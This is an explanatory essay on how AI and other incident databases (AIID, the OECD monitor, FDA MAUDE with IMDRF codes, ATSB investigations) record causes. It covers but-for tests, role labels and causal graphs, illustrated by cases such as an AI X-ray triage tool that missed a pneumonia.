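# How incident databases code causal roles, and what AI incident taxonomies miss

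## What incident databases record

An incident database is a collection of records about events that harmed people, property or the environment, or nearly did. Aviation, medicine and workplace safety have had such databases for decades, mostly run by government agencies. Databases of AI incidents are more recent. One of the main ones is the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive that began as a spreadsheet in 2018 and is run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. The Collaborative's executive director, Sean McGregor, told a US government workshop that the archive held 6,173 reports by May 2026 (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*).

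A record in an incident database usually combines a free-text narrative of what happened with codes, which are values that someone picks from fixed lists so that a computer can sort and count the records. Some codes are causal, meaning that they record what caused or contributed to the event. A causal code assigns a device, a person or an AI system a role in the harm, such as its source, its trigger or a safeguard that failed. People who study thousands of records work from the codes because there are too many narratives to read, so whatever the code list leaves out is very hard to find.

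### From event to code

Suppose an infusion pump delivers too much of a drug and the hospital tells the manufacturer. The manufacturer files a report with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes it in its medical device database, MAUDE. The submitter chooses codes for the device problem, the effect on the patient, and the type of event, such as death, serious injury or malfunction, according to FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*. The report also has free-text fields for a description of the event and for the manufacturer's own comments or evaluation. If the manufacturer later files a follow-up, its device codes are added to the earlier ones. In March 2026, the agency began to merge its separate reporting systems into one, according to Al-Faruque's *FDA consolidates adverse events reporting systems* (2026). The merger does not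 change the reporting requirements for device companies, according to *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

An AIID record starts from a published document, often a news story, which anyone may submit. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) distinguishes the report, which is evidence, from the incident record, which is the editors' short account of the event. One of its examples is an emergency bankruptcy motion from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell that contained AI-generated legal errors. An editor who receives such a story checks that it describes a specific event, that an AI system contributed to the event, that somebody was harmed or nearly harmed, and that the evidence is good enough. The editor then writes a cautious title and a description of about 500 characters, sets a date, and fills in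 fields for the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved. The editor tags the firm both by name and with the broader label "Law firms", so that users can find similar cases. If nobody has disclosed which AI tool the lawyers used, the editor must not guess at the developer.

One record may draw on several reports, which may disagree. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2021), which introduced the AI Incident Database, describes a single record for the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes with 18 reports attached. McGregor notes that people disagree about how far technology or human factors contributed to the crashes. The attached reports preserve that disagreement, but anyone assigning a causal code must either settle it or code both sides.

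The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has automated nearly the whole process of turning news reports into database entries. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor takes clusters of news articles from a commercial news service. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a small language model discards clusters that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the most common article label replaces the cluster's label if the two differ. Another model uses the top three articles to write the title and summary and to assign values such as harm type and severity. Few of the roughly 1,000 events a day remain after filtering (OECD gives both ten and thirty as the daily average).

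### The basic terms

All these systems use the term "harm" broadly. At the AIID, it includes injury, financial loss, damaged reputations and interference with civil liberties, but excludes ordinary inconvenience. Thousands of complaints that a chatbot is offline do not count as an incident unless the outage leads to something worse.

The word "incident" means different things in aviation and in the AI databases. In aviation, McGregor explains, an accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an incident only raises the risk of an accident. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it becomes an accident if it burns them. The AI databases use "incident" for the harm itself. McGregor recalls that the AIID chose the word because "accidents", "failures" and "malfunctions" would have left out intentional harms, and "vulnerabilities" and "hazards" do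 not name events.

A hazard is a source of potential harm, and a near miss is an event that could have led to harm but did not. The two main AI databases classify near misses differently. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), the OECD's paper on terminology, places them among hazards. The AIID counts a "near harm" as an incident if something outside the system prevented the injury. In Atherton and McGregor's example, if a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, the event is a near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually is not, because a built-in safeguard contained it. This rule keeps trivial events out of the archive, but it also leaves few records of safeguards that worked, so nobody can use the archive to weigh the harm that safeguards do against the harm they prevent.

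The Code of Federal Regulations' *21 C.F.R. Subpart A—General Provisions* defines a device malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. The specifications include every claim on the label. Under this definition, harm and malfunction can each occur without the other.

The databases define "cause" differently. The AIID uses a but-for test of whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The FDA's threshold is lower. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2002), a device "caused or contributed" to a death or serious injury if it "was or may have been a factor", including when the event results from poor design, labelling or user error. A contributing factor helps to bring about an event without being its main cause. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025)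 classes a self-driving car that misreads road signals and collides as a direct cause, and a traffic management system that steers vehicles badly, adding to congestion during an emergency response, as a contributing factor. The distinction depends on which reason the coder regards as primary, which the framework gives no way to measure.

### Two definitions of an AI incident

The AIID counts an event as an AI incident if an AI system is "implicated" in an "alleged harm or near harm" to people, property or the environment. The OECD's definition covers an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm may be to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment.

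Both definitions accept weak causal links. For Atherton and McGregor, an implicated system must have played an important role in the chain of events, but it need not be the sole or dominant cause. Their but-for question excludes some cases, such as a company's AI programme exposing employee data because of conventional access controls. AI was the purpose of that programme but had no part in the leak. The OECD's definition contains no comparable test and states no limit on "indirectly". It also reaches further back in time, since Perset and Aranda count harm from the development of a system, such as training on copyrighted material. They expressly include events that arise when two or more AI systems interact.

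The definitions also differ in whether they treat harm as alleged or established. The AIID's definition uses the word "alleged", so the database records what sources claim, and its editors do not judge whether the claims are true. The OECD's definition presents the harm and its link to the AI system as facts. The difference is smaller in practice, because the OECD says it does not independently verify the information in its monitor.

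Broad admission criteria help a young field because they let in cases of deliberate misuse and cases where a tool worked properly in the wrong setting. Two years after the AIID's public launch, a backlog of risks that had not yet produced an event had built up in its review queue. In response, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced a separate category for them, called "issues". Admission to either database shows only that somebody connected an AI system to a harm, so the causal codes have to show what the system did to bring the harm about.

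### Who assigns the codes

A code can draw only on the information available to the person or program that assigns it. A device manufacturer has the design files and sometimes the returned device, but it did not see the event and has an obvious interest in which cause is recorded. FDA warns that a causal relationship is especially hard to establish when nobody has verified the circumstances or examined the device directly. An employer who describes a workplace injury knows the site, the shift and the task, but may know very little about how the machine works inside.

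Government investigators have the most access to evidence. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, can examine wreckage and interview survivors before it issues a probable cause, its formal statement of why an accident happened. When an investigation is complete, the NTSB adds a report to its aviation database, with a searchable narrative and fields such as location, weather, aircraft and phase of flight. McGregor used this database as a model for the AI Incident Database (AIID). These investigations are too slow and expensive for any agency to carry out for every faulty pump or chatbot.

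AIID editors work from public documents, so they know only what a journalist, a court or a company chose to disclose. A language model that codes the same documents has no more information than the editors do. A research team at MIT runs such a model over the AIID's reports to classify each incident and list possible causes. The results may well be useful for sorting, but they are inferences from press accounts, and any listed cause that no reporter looked into can only be a guess.

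The OECD's monitor gathers articles for about four days after an event, and its models generate the summary and coded values when the event enters the database. Findings about cause tend to arrive much later, so codes assigned in the first week will often reflect an early theory of what happened.

### What the codes are for

People consult causal codes for several purposes, which call for different codes. Researchers look for patterns across many events, and regulators look for products that need a recall. Engineers want to know what to test. Courts, insurers and the public want to know who was responsible. *AI Incident Collection*, an explainer from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, starts from the principle that a collection's goals should guide what it gathers, from whom and when.

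To find patterns, a researcher needs a short, stable list of categories that coders apply to every record in the same way. The AIID deliberately lets different organisations attach their own classification schemes instead, so that rival views of an incident can coexist. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that none of those schemes covers the full database, so no scheme allows a complete count of incidents by cause.

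Designing tests requires details that a short list of codes leaves out. McGregor cites a camera system in China that publicly shamed a woman for jaywalking because her picture was on the side of a passing bus. An engineer who reads that story knows to include images of faces on vehicles in safety tests. The code "recognition error" would be correct but too general to suggest that test.

For a recall, identifying the product and reporting quickly matter more than explaining the incident fully. The European Commission's draft form for serious AI incidents follows this logic, according to Sidhu and colleagues. It collects serial or batch numbers, software versions and a likely cause, and leaves the definitive root cause to a final report. A regulator who wants early warning should accept many tentative codes, including some that turn out to be wrong.

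Liability is the strongest pressure against tentative coding, because a tentative code can look like an admission of fault. Under federal rules, a device report is not necessarily an admission that the device caused or contributed to the event, and some firms add their own disclaimers. According to McGregor, collecting data on accidents and malfunctions is politically difficult because the data serve both as safety information and as evidence of product liability. A manufacturer that expects a lawsuit has reason to choose the vaguest code available. It therefore matters who receives the report, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares systems under regulatory and non-regulatory agencies. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that the field has no consensus on what incident reports are for.

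### Three patterns of harm

Three kinds of event are particularly hard to classify with causal codes. In protective-mechanism harm, the action of a safeguard causes the injury, as when an airbag inflates as its maker specified and hurts a small child in the front seat. In interaction harm, the damage comes from how components act on one another. For example, two hospital programs that each meet their own specifications exchange a patient's weight in different units, and the patient receives the wrong dose. In reliance harm, a person trusts an automated system more than its performance warrants. Perset and colleagues illustrate overreliance with a physician who accepts the wrong treatment suggested by an AI diagnosis tool.

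A coder who looks for a malfunction may find none in the first two cases, because the airbag and the hospital programs each met their specifications. The diagnosis tool did make an error, but if its maker advertised it as right nine times in ten, that error is arguably within specification. If the coder does record a malfunction, the code covers the tool's bad suggestion but omits the physician's decision to follow it.

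If a device works as designed but someone is injured, the event will usually still enter a database, because the admission rules cover more than malfunctions. But if the list of device problems includes only failures, the coder must either choose a failure that did not happen or record no device problem. When an airbag deploys as designed and a child escapes unhurt, there is no injury or malfunction to report, and quite possibly no record.

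## What a causal code can and cannot say

Causal codes come in four structures, each of which can record more than the one before. In a single cause field, the coder picks one value, such as "operator error". With a set of labels, the coder picks every value that applies. Labels with roles also record the part each factor played, such as cause, contributing factor or failed safeguard. Linked events show which factor led to which, either as a sequence in time or as a causal graph, which has an arrow from each event to the events it helped cause.

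### One accident, two stories

Suppose an operator pumps a hot chemical into a tank. A sensor measures the level, an alarm sounds when the sensor reads "full", and the operator then stops the pump. One night the tank overflows and the chemical burns a worker. Investigators name a faulty sensor, the alarm and the operator as factors.

In the false-alarm story, a loose connection makes the sensor report a full tank when the tank is half empty. After weeks of false alarms, the operator switches the alarm off, so nothing sounds when the tank does fill. In the silent-alarm story, the sensor has jammed at a low reading, so the alarm stays silent. The operator, unaware of this, has opened the wrong valve and is pumping into a tank that was already nearly full.

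The two stories call for different repairs. A self-test that detects jammed sensors would have helped in the silent-alarm story, and so would better markings on the valves. The operator in the false-alarm story needed an alarm worth listening to. A coder might record the stories like this:

| Structure | False-alarm story | Silent-alarm story |
|---|---|---|
| Single cause field | Operator | Operator |
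| Set of labels | Sensor, alarm, operator | Sensor, alarm, operator |
| Labels with roles | Cause: operator. Contributing factors: sensor, alarm | Cause: operator. Contributing factor: sensor. Failed safeguard: alarm |
| Causal graph | Sensor fault → false alarms → operator switches alarm off → overflow | Jammed sensor → silent alarm → overflow; operator opens wrong valve → overflow |

When a database has only one field for cause, choosing the entry is hard because the coder has to rank the factors and discard all but one. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) describes its own experience with this in *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008). Its predecessor published one "cause" per accident until 1983, when it faced criticism at a tribunal hearing for listing only a pilot's action and leaving out other causal factors.

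When coders can assign several labels to an incident, they do not have to rank its causes. They make a yes-or-no decision for each value on the list, so no factor has to be left out. The result still depends on how strict they are about including a factor. After 1983 the Australian investigators listed "significant factors", but they generally wanted near certainty before listing one. Their lists therefore consisted mostly of technical problems and pilot actions close in time to the accident, and rarely included organisational problems.

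A set of labels does not record how the factors are connected. With three factors, each of the three pairs can have no arrow, an arrow one way or an arrow the other way, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 diagrams. Two of these are loops, in which each factor causes the next and the last causes the first. That leaves 25 without loops (acyclic graphs), and the label set "sensor, alarm, operator" is the same for all of them. If the graph also shows which factors led directly to the overflow, the number rises to 25 × 8 = 200.

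Many of these graphs are impossible because they show a later event causing an earlier one. Switching off the alarm, for example, could not have loosened the sensor's connection weeks earlier. If the investigator knows the order of the three events, each pair has either an arrow from the earlier event to the later one or no arrow, which leaves 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 graphs. A dated sequence is therefore an easy substitute for a graph, though it doesn't show whether an earlier event led to a later one or merely came before it.

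Roles distinguish the two stories in the table, but only barely. The alarm was silent during the overflow in both stories, so another coder could reasonably enter "failed safeguard" for each, which would make the records look much more alike. A role also can't show that the operator switched the alarm off because of the false alarms.

Role labels can also obscure what the investigators knew. ATSB's *Investigation report terminology* distinguishes a "contributing factor" from an "other factor that increased risk". The second label covers both factors that probably did not contribute and factors for which the evidence was too thin to decide, so reading it as "did not contribute" will sometimes be wrong. A further category, "other finding", can include events that "saved the day", which many incident databases have no way to record.

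Linked events take the most work to code. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each arrow between two factors needs its own evidence. The coder must also split what each thing or person did into separate events. In the false-alarm story, the alarm affected the operator, who then affected the alarm, so a diagram with one box per component would contain a loop. Using one box for the false alarms and another for the operator switching the alarm off removes the loop.

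### The but-for test

Investigators and courts mostly use the same but-for test that the AIID applies to AI systems to decide whether a factor belongs in the record. A factor is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes this as by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in criminal law and in the law of civil wrongs. Several factors can pass the test at once. In the silent-alarm story, either a working sensor or opening the right valve would presumably have prevented the overflow.

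The but-for test fails when two sufficient causes coincide. The legal philosopher Tony Honoré, whom the ATSB quotes, gives the case of two huntsmen who independently and simultaneously shoot a third person dead. Had only one of them fired, the victim would still have died, so by the test neither huntsman caused the death. The same problem arises if the tank's sensor has jammed and the alarm's cable has also come loose. Either fault alone would keep the alarm silent, so by the test neither caused the silence.

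The counterfactual test also fails when one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. In a standard example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's passes through the space where the bottle was. Suzy's throw broke the bottle, but without it Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later.

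Philosophers handle this case with a causal model, which consists of variables and equations that show how each variable depends on others. Here each variable is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

- Suzy's rock hits if Suzy throws.
- Billy's rock hits if Billy throws and Suzy's rock does not hit.
- The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

If the analyst sets Suzy's throw to 0 in the equations, Billy's rock hits and the bottle still shatters, so the but-for test wrongly rules out Suzy's throw as a cause. The analyst can correct this by holding Billy's rock to its actual outcome, a miss, and then removing Suzy's throw. The bottle now survives, so Suzy's throw was a cause. Removing Billy's throw while holding Suzy's hit fixed changes nothing, so his throw was not a cause. For the two huntsmen, the analyst has to go further and suppose that one of them never fired, which makes the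 outcome depend on the other's shot.

One legal answer to this problem is Richard Wright's NESS test, under which a factor is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result. Each huntsman's shot belongs to such a set, so each counts as a cause. The ATSB notes that this test is more complex, leaves some problems unsolved and is not widely used.

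Both remedies require the analyst to know how the factors connect. Coders who have only a list of labels cannot use either remedy. If they apply the plain but-for test to two coinciding faults, they may record neither fault.

The but-for test can also admit too many factors. In one of the ATSB's examples, a train driver arrives ten minutes late for work, the train leaves ten minutes late, and it hits a bus at a level crossing. The collision would not have happened if the driver had been on time, but nobody would learn anything useful from the code "driver late". The ATSB therefore counts only factors that increase risk and have a meaningful connection to the accident. Investigators have to judge whether a factor meets these two conditions, because the but-for test cannot determine that.

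### How sure, and about which link?

Investigators can seldom be certain what would have happened without a given factor. The ATSB asks whether the accident would "probably" not have occurred without it, and defines "probably" as a likelihood of about two in three or more. This definition drew objections after a fatal crash near Lockhart River, Queensland, in 2005. Australia's aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Safety Authority, thought the threshold too low. The state coroner, who otherwise praised the investigation, doubted that anyone could measure judgements about human behaviour so precisely.

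A threshold is also hard to interpret without knowing what it applies to. An investigator can judge each factor against the accident itself, or judge each link in the chain separately. Suppose a shift roster led to fatigue, fatigue to a missed course change, and the missed change to a ship running aground, with each link 70 per cent likely. The roster passes a two-in-three threshold if the investigator judges each link separately. But if the links are independent, the probability that the roster led to the grounding through this chain is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent, which is below the threshold.

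The ATSB prefers the link-by-link method because factors far back in the chain, such as rosters and procedures, are often the ones most worth fixing. The method has a weakness that philosophers know well. In an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Ned Hall, a falling boulder causes a hiker to duck, and ducking allows the hiker to keep walking. Both links hold, but it seems odd to say that the boulder caused the hiker to keep walking. David Lewis, who developed the best-known counterfactual theory, accepted that conclusion, but others reject it.

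A finding about one link in a causal chain is also easy to misread when it is separated from the rest of the chain. The Lockhart River report concluded that weaknesses in the regulator's oversight helped explain why it had not detected problems in the airline's safety management. Those problems were connected, through further steps, to the crew's actions. The regulator's chief executive responded by denying that the regulator had "caused the errors on the flight deck", which the report had not alleged. A set of labels is easy to misread in the same way, because it would list "regulator" and "crew" together without showing the steps between them.

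### Root cause, probable cause and contributing factor

These three terms serve different purposes and are not grades on one scale. A root cause identifies what an organisation should fix. OSHA's *The Importance of Root Cause Analysis During Incident Investigation*, a fact sheet from the US workplace safety regulator, defines it as an underlying, system-related reason that points to correctable failures. The term therefore concerns future safety. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a book chapter from the University of Glasgow, likewise distinguishes root causes, which threaten future safety, from causal factors, which characterise a particular incident.

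A probable cause is what most likely made a particular past accident happen. An investigator can state it correctly without finding anything an organisation could change. In practice, it also affects who pays. A RAND study from 2000, quoted by the ATSB, reported that people involved in litigation over US air accidents treated the NTSB's findings as a "roadmap to liability". It also found that the NTSB required more certainty to call a cause "probable" when the accident had a higher public profile.

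Organisations define contributing factors differently. NASA's definition, as the ATSB reports it, covers a condition that may have contributed but whose removal would not by itself have prevented the outcome. Such a factor fails the but-for test by definition, whereas the ATSB's own contributing factors have to pass a version of that test. IFALPA's *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023) quotes the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which require only that removing the factor would have made the accident less probable or less severe. A combined count of "contributing factors" from these three bodies would therefore mix three different definitions.

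"Cause" is also loosely defined. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) follows ICAO in defining causes as actions, omissions, events or conditions "which led to the accident or incident", but does not explain what "led to" means. It also requires investigators to determine "cause(s) and/or contributing factors" without defining contributing factors. An ICAO (2008) working paper quotes a more usable definition from the organisation's manual, in which a cause is something that, if eliminated, would have prevented the occurrence or reduced the injuries.

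IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, wants the word "cause" removed from accident reports. It argues that journalists read only the paragraph under that heading and come away with someone to blame. Pilots have an interest in this, since they are often the ones blamed. But the argument is consistent with Wright's point about law, that "the cause" is short for the cause most significant for our purpose. If a gardener fails to water the flowers and they die, people blame the gardener and not the Queen, who did not water them either. A single cause field records which cause was selected, but not the purpose for which it was selected.

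### Three questions for any scheme

A coding scheme can fall short on a pattern of harm in three ways, so there are three questions to put to it.

1. Is there a value for the pattern? If the list has no entry for an alarm that someone switched off because of false alarms, coders will scatter such cases over "alarm", "operator" and "other".
2. Can a coder tell the pattern apart from its near relatives? The value "alarm problem" covers an alarm that sounds too often and one that never sounds, just as "airbag" covers both an airbag that injures and one that fails to protect.
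3. Can the record link the pattern to the other factors? Without a link, a researcher can find records that mention both an alarm and an operator but cannot pick out those in which one affected the other.

Even a plain list of labels can record some causal links. Its designers could add the value "alarm disabled after false alarms", which combines two events and the link between them in one code. This works well for patterns that someone has foreseen, but it becomes unwieldy as the combinations multiply and doesn't help with patterns nobody has noticed yet. Links between events also have limits, since some system theories attribute accidents to how the parts of a system control one another rather than to chains of events.

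### The case for coarse codes

Coarse codes can still be a better choice than causal graphs for some databases. They are quick to assign, which matters when a database receives thousands of reports. They are also easier to keep comparable over time, because a short list of broad values needs less revision than a long list of fine ones. Coarse codes also suit reports with little detail. If a news story says only that a tank overflowed after an alarm failed, the story supports the code "alarm", but a coder would have to invent the causal links for a graph. Most databases also keep a narrative beside the codes, so readers may still find details from the source that the codes omit.

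The ATSB replaced its old accident database in the 2000s partly because the "very complex data model" made trend analysis and research difficult. This is one agency's account of one system, and the design may have been more at fault than the amount of detail. Still, the agency had trained investigators and first-hand evidence, and most incident databases have neither. It also chose a single, unranked class of contributing factor, partly because ranking would require its investigators to make more decisions.

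The argument for coding only labels is strongest where people want to count broad factors, such as how many accidents involved an alarm. It is weaker for interaction harm and reliance harm, which are defined by how one thing affected another. The narrative can supply that connection only if its writer mentioned it and somebody later reads it. A causal graph can be reduced to a set of labels afterwards, but not rebuilt from them. Where an investigator has already established the links, leaving them out of the coded record saves a little data entry but discards the findings that took the most work.

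## How FDA device reports code causes

FDA receives more than two million reports a year of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that may involve medical devices, according to its *MDR Data Files*. It publishes these reports in MAUDE. The files for 2025 contain 2,888,001 device records, compared with 1,050,403 for 2018. Records outnumber events because a report about two devices produces two device records, and a hospital and a manufacturer may each report the same event.

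### Who reports, and what

FDA requires manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Hospitals and other "user facilities" must report deaths to both FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Importers must report deaths and serious injuries to FDA, and malfunctions to the manufacturer. Doctors, patients and carers may report if they wish. More than 95 per cent of reports come from manufacturers, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, so most events reach the database in the manufacturer's words.

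The event types death and injury describe what happened to the patient, whereas malfunction describes the device. If a pump breaks and injures someone, the report is classified as an injury, and the event type alone doesn't show that the pump broke. A study led by Alexander Everhart of Washington University counted 13,587 death reports, 1,552,268 injury reports and 2,866,693 malfunction reports between September 2019 and December 2022, according to HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late*. Malfunctions therefore made up about 65 per cent of the total and deaths about 0.3 per cent.

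None of these reports establishes that a device caused the harm. FDA warns that nobody can determine from the reports alone how often an event occurs or what caused it, because many events go unreported, some reports are inaccurate, and nobody knows how often people use each device. For the same reasons, it advises against using MAUDE to compare event rates between devices.

FDA planned to replace MAUDE with its new combined system by the end of May 2026, but *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) shows that MAUDE was still receiving monthly updates in August. The change will affect coding slightly, since electronic reports will no longer support some existing adverse event codes, according to Morgan Lewis.

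### Seven groups of codes

The codes come from a shared terminology that national regulators maintain through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). The terminology has seven groups of codes, each identified by a letter. *Considerations for the selection of IMDRF Adverse Event Terminology*, a guide that IMDRF (2026) published in February, explains what question the codes in each group should answer. FDA's *How to Code an MDR Adverse Event Report* explains who must supply the codes.

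| Group | Question | Who must answer | In FDA's public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Device problem | What problem did people observe? | Manufacturers, importers, user facilities | Yes |
| G: Component | Which part was involved or affected? | Manufacturers, importers, user facilities | No |
| E: Clinical signs | What symptoms or conditions resulted? | Manufacturers, importers, user facilities | Yes |
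| F: Health impact | What were the consequences for the person? | Manufacturers, importers, user facilities | No |
| B: Type of investigation | How did the manufacturer investigate? | Manufacturers | No |
| C: Findings | What did the investigation find? | Manufacturers | No |
| D: Conclusion | What was the root cause? | Manufacturers | No |

The questions cover what people saw, then what happened to the patient, then what the manufacturer later concluded. Of the four structures for causal codes, this system is closest to labels with roles, because the letter shows whether a code describes an observed problem, a finding or a root cause.

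Within most groups, longer codes are more specific. A09 covers problems with a device's output, A0908 covers incorrect results, and A090803 is a false negative. Group A has 27 top-level categories, which include protective measures, compatibility and use of the device as well as mechanical and electrical problems. Group D's codes are much broader by design, and IMDRF leaves the detail to the narrative. Its examples for D03, manufacturing, include a loose nozzle on a production machine, a wrong chemical mix in blood tubes and a catheter balloon of the wrong stiffness.

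According to FDA's *MDR Adverse Event Codes*, each of FDA's own numeric codes maps to a single IMDRF code. Electronic reporters may use either code. FDA no longer adds codes at a manufacturer's request. Anyone who wants a new one must apply to IMDRF, which accepted 128 of 380 change requests in its 2025 round, according to slides from IMDRF (2026).

Reporters may enter several codes from the same group, but the codes do not show how they are connected. In one of IMDRF's examples, surgeons remove an implant because its battery has run down too soon. The first report uses the codes "battery" and "premature discharge". The manufacturer then finds that a faulty capacitor was draining the battery, and the final report adds "capacitor", "electrical component problem" and "component failure". A reader who saw only the combined list could not tell which component had failed and which had merely run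 down. IMDRF recommends that reporting systems make it easier to link component codes to the other groups, but the terminology does not link them.

The public data contain even less about cause. FDA's downloadable files include the codes for device problems and clinical signs, but not those for findings or root causes. Researchers who want to count root causes must therefore extract them from the narratives, and the files for 2025 contain about six million narrative records.

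### A missed pneumonia

Example 20 in the IMDRF guide uses all seven groups to code an incident involving an AI system. A hospital uses software that examines chest X-rays and flags suspected pneumonia so that someone reviews those images first. The software fails to flag the X-ray of a 73-year-old with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung condition. The patient is diagnosed and treated late and needs intensive care.

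The manufacturer finds that its training data included too few elderly patients with other illnesses. As a result, the software mistook patterns common in COPD patients for normal variation. IMDRF assigns these codes:

| Group | Codes |
|---|---|
| A: Device problem | A090803 False negative result |
| G: Component | G02008 Computer software |
| E: Clinical signs | E0733 Pneumonia |
| F: Health impact | F13 Misdiagnosis; F04 Delay to diagnosis; F05 Delay to treatment; F30 Disease progression; F07 Exacerbation of existing condition |
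| B: Type of investigation | B24 Event history log review; B15 Analysis of information from user or third party |
| C: Findings | C1010 AI training/validation problem identified |
| D: Conclusion | D19 Cause traced to AI training/validation process |

This example gives most of a causal chain, in which poor training led to a false negative, which led to a late diagnosis and a sicker patient. But the software only ranked X-rays for review, and neither the narrative nor the codes include what the radiologist did. The unflagged image may have sat in a queue, in which case a limit on waiting times would have helped. Or a radiologist may have looked at it promptly, noticed something doubtful and dismissed it because the software hadn't flagged the image. Better training data might have prevented the harm in either case, but the hospital would need to know which happened before it could fix its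 own procedures. The terminology has codes for problems with use, but the example gives no reason to choose one.

The codes also omit evidence that an update may have introduced the problem. According to the narrative, the manufacturer found the problem only in version 2.3 of the software, after an update meant to improve the detection of other conditions. A search for faults introduced by updates would miss this case unless it covered the narratives.

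In MAUDE's public data, the only codes left in such a report would be "False Negative Result" and "Pneumonia". FDA does not publish the groups that contain C1010 and D19, the only two codes that identify this as an AI failure.

### Unserviced brakes

In Example 17, an elderly woman in a powered wheelchair is waiting at a red light when, by her account, the chair starts moving into a busy intersection by itself. She tries to turn it, goes over the kerb and is thrown from the seat. A technician finds nothing to explain the movement, but the brakes are overdue for maintenance.

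In its wheelchair example, IMDRF codes the unintended movement, the injuries and the investigation, but not the neglected brakes, which it calls an independent finding not directly related to the root cause. Yet the example's conclusion code is D15, "Cause Not Established", and it is hard to see how anyone could rule out a connection to an unknown cause. Neglected brakes would not set a wheelchair moving, but working brakes might have stopped it, in which case the brakes were a failed safeguard. The narrative doesn't contain enough detail to tell whether working brakes would have stopped it, so Australia's accident investigators could have recorded the brakes as an "other factor that increased risk".

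A good reason to leave such findings out is that technicians often find some defect when they inspect an old device. Coding every defect would fill searches for brake problems with accidents that had nothing to do with brakes. But without those codes, if overdue brakes turned up in fifty similar accidents, nothing in the coding would connect them.

The example also mistakenly omits a C code. IMDRF expects at least one code from every group, but here it enters D15 under both findings and conclusions.

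### Complete reports with little information

Each group has values for missing information. A manufacturer that knows only the name of the device can therefore submit a report that IMDRF considers fully and correctly coded. IMDRF sensibly reasons that an explicit "insufficient information" shows that the reporter did not overlook the field. Manufacturers cannot use the codes for a pending investigation in a final report, but they can still conclude that the cause is "not established", as in six of the guide's twenty examples. Example 10 is less consistent because its conclusion code is "Cause Traced to Component Failure", but according to its narrative, the root cause of the broken bone plate "cannot be determined".

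These values are common. Between 29 April and 27 August 2026, "Adverse Event Without Identified Device or Use Problem" was the fourth most common device problem code, with 72,988 uses, according to openFDA, the agency's public data service. "Insufficient Device Problem Information" had 17,981 uses and "Appropriate Device Problem Term/Code Not Available" had 15,295. The first is hard to interpret because it fits a device that worked as designed while the patient still came to harm, but a manufacturer that has barely investigated could also choose it. IMDRF also has "No Apparent Adverse Event", which its guide applies to a defibrillator that worked correctly on a patient who died. FDA reserves that code for its own staff.

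Vague coding is especially common in summary reports, which cover several events at once. FDA said in 2019 that it had ended its main summary programme, but it still allowed such reports through undisclosed exemptions, according to Kenner's *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people* (2026). Kenner describes a study in *The BMJ* in which 57 per cent of the summary reports identified no device or use problem and 38 per cent gave "insufficient information" as the device problem. Eleven per cent wrongly stated that they covered a single event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count.

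### How well the system handles AI devices

*Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the standard names for device types in MAUDE do not identify AI products, so its research team had to screen reports by hand to find those about AI-enabled devices. The team also tried automated text analysis, but it was not accurate enough.

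Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98 per cent of the reports, so the sample is a poor basis for conclusions about AI devices in general. Manufacturers classed 91 per cent of the reports as malfunctions, compared with 77 per cent for other devices. No report gave the location of the event, and 73 per cent did not show whether the person who first reported it was a health professional, compared with 43 per cent for all devices.

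Babic and colleagues found that many narratives did not match the event type. Both deaths in the sample involved users of a blood glucose monitor, and both narratives indicated that the device was not responsible. Under FDA's rules, neither report should have been classed as a death. IMDRF has a health impact code for this situation, F29, "Death Not Related to Reported Adverse Event", but FDA does not publish that group of codes. The same monitor had 231 reports classed as malfunctions, and many of those narratives attributed the problem to the user. One user, for example, had loaded an expired cartridge of test strips.

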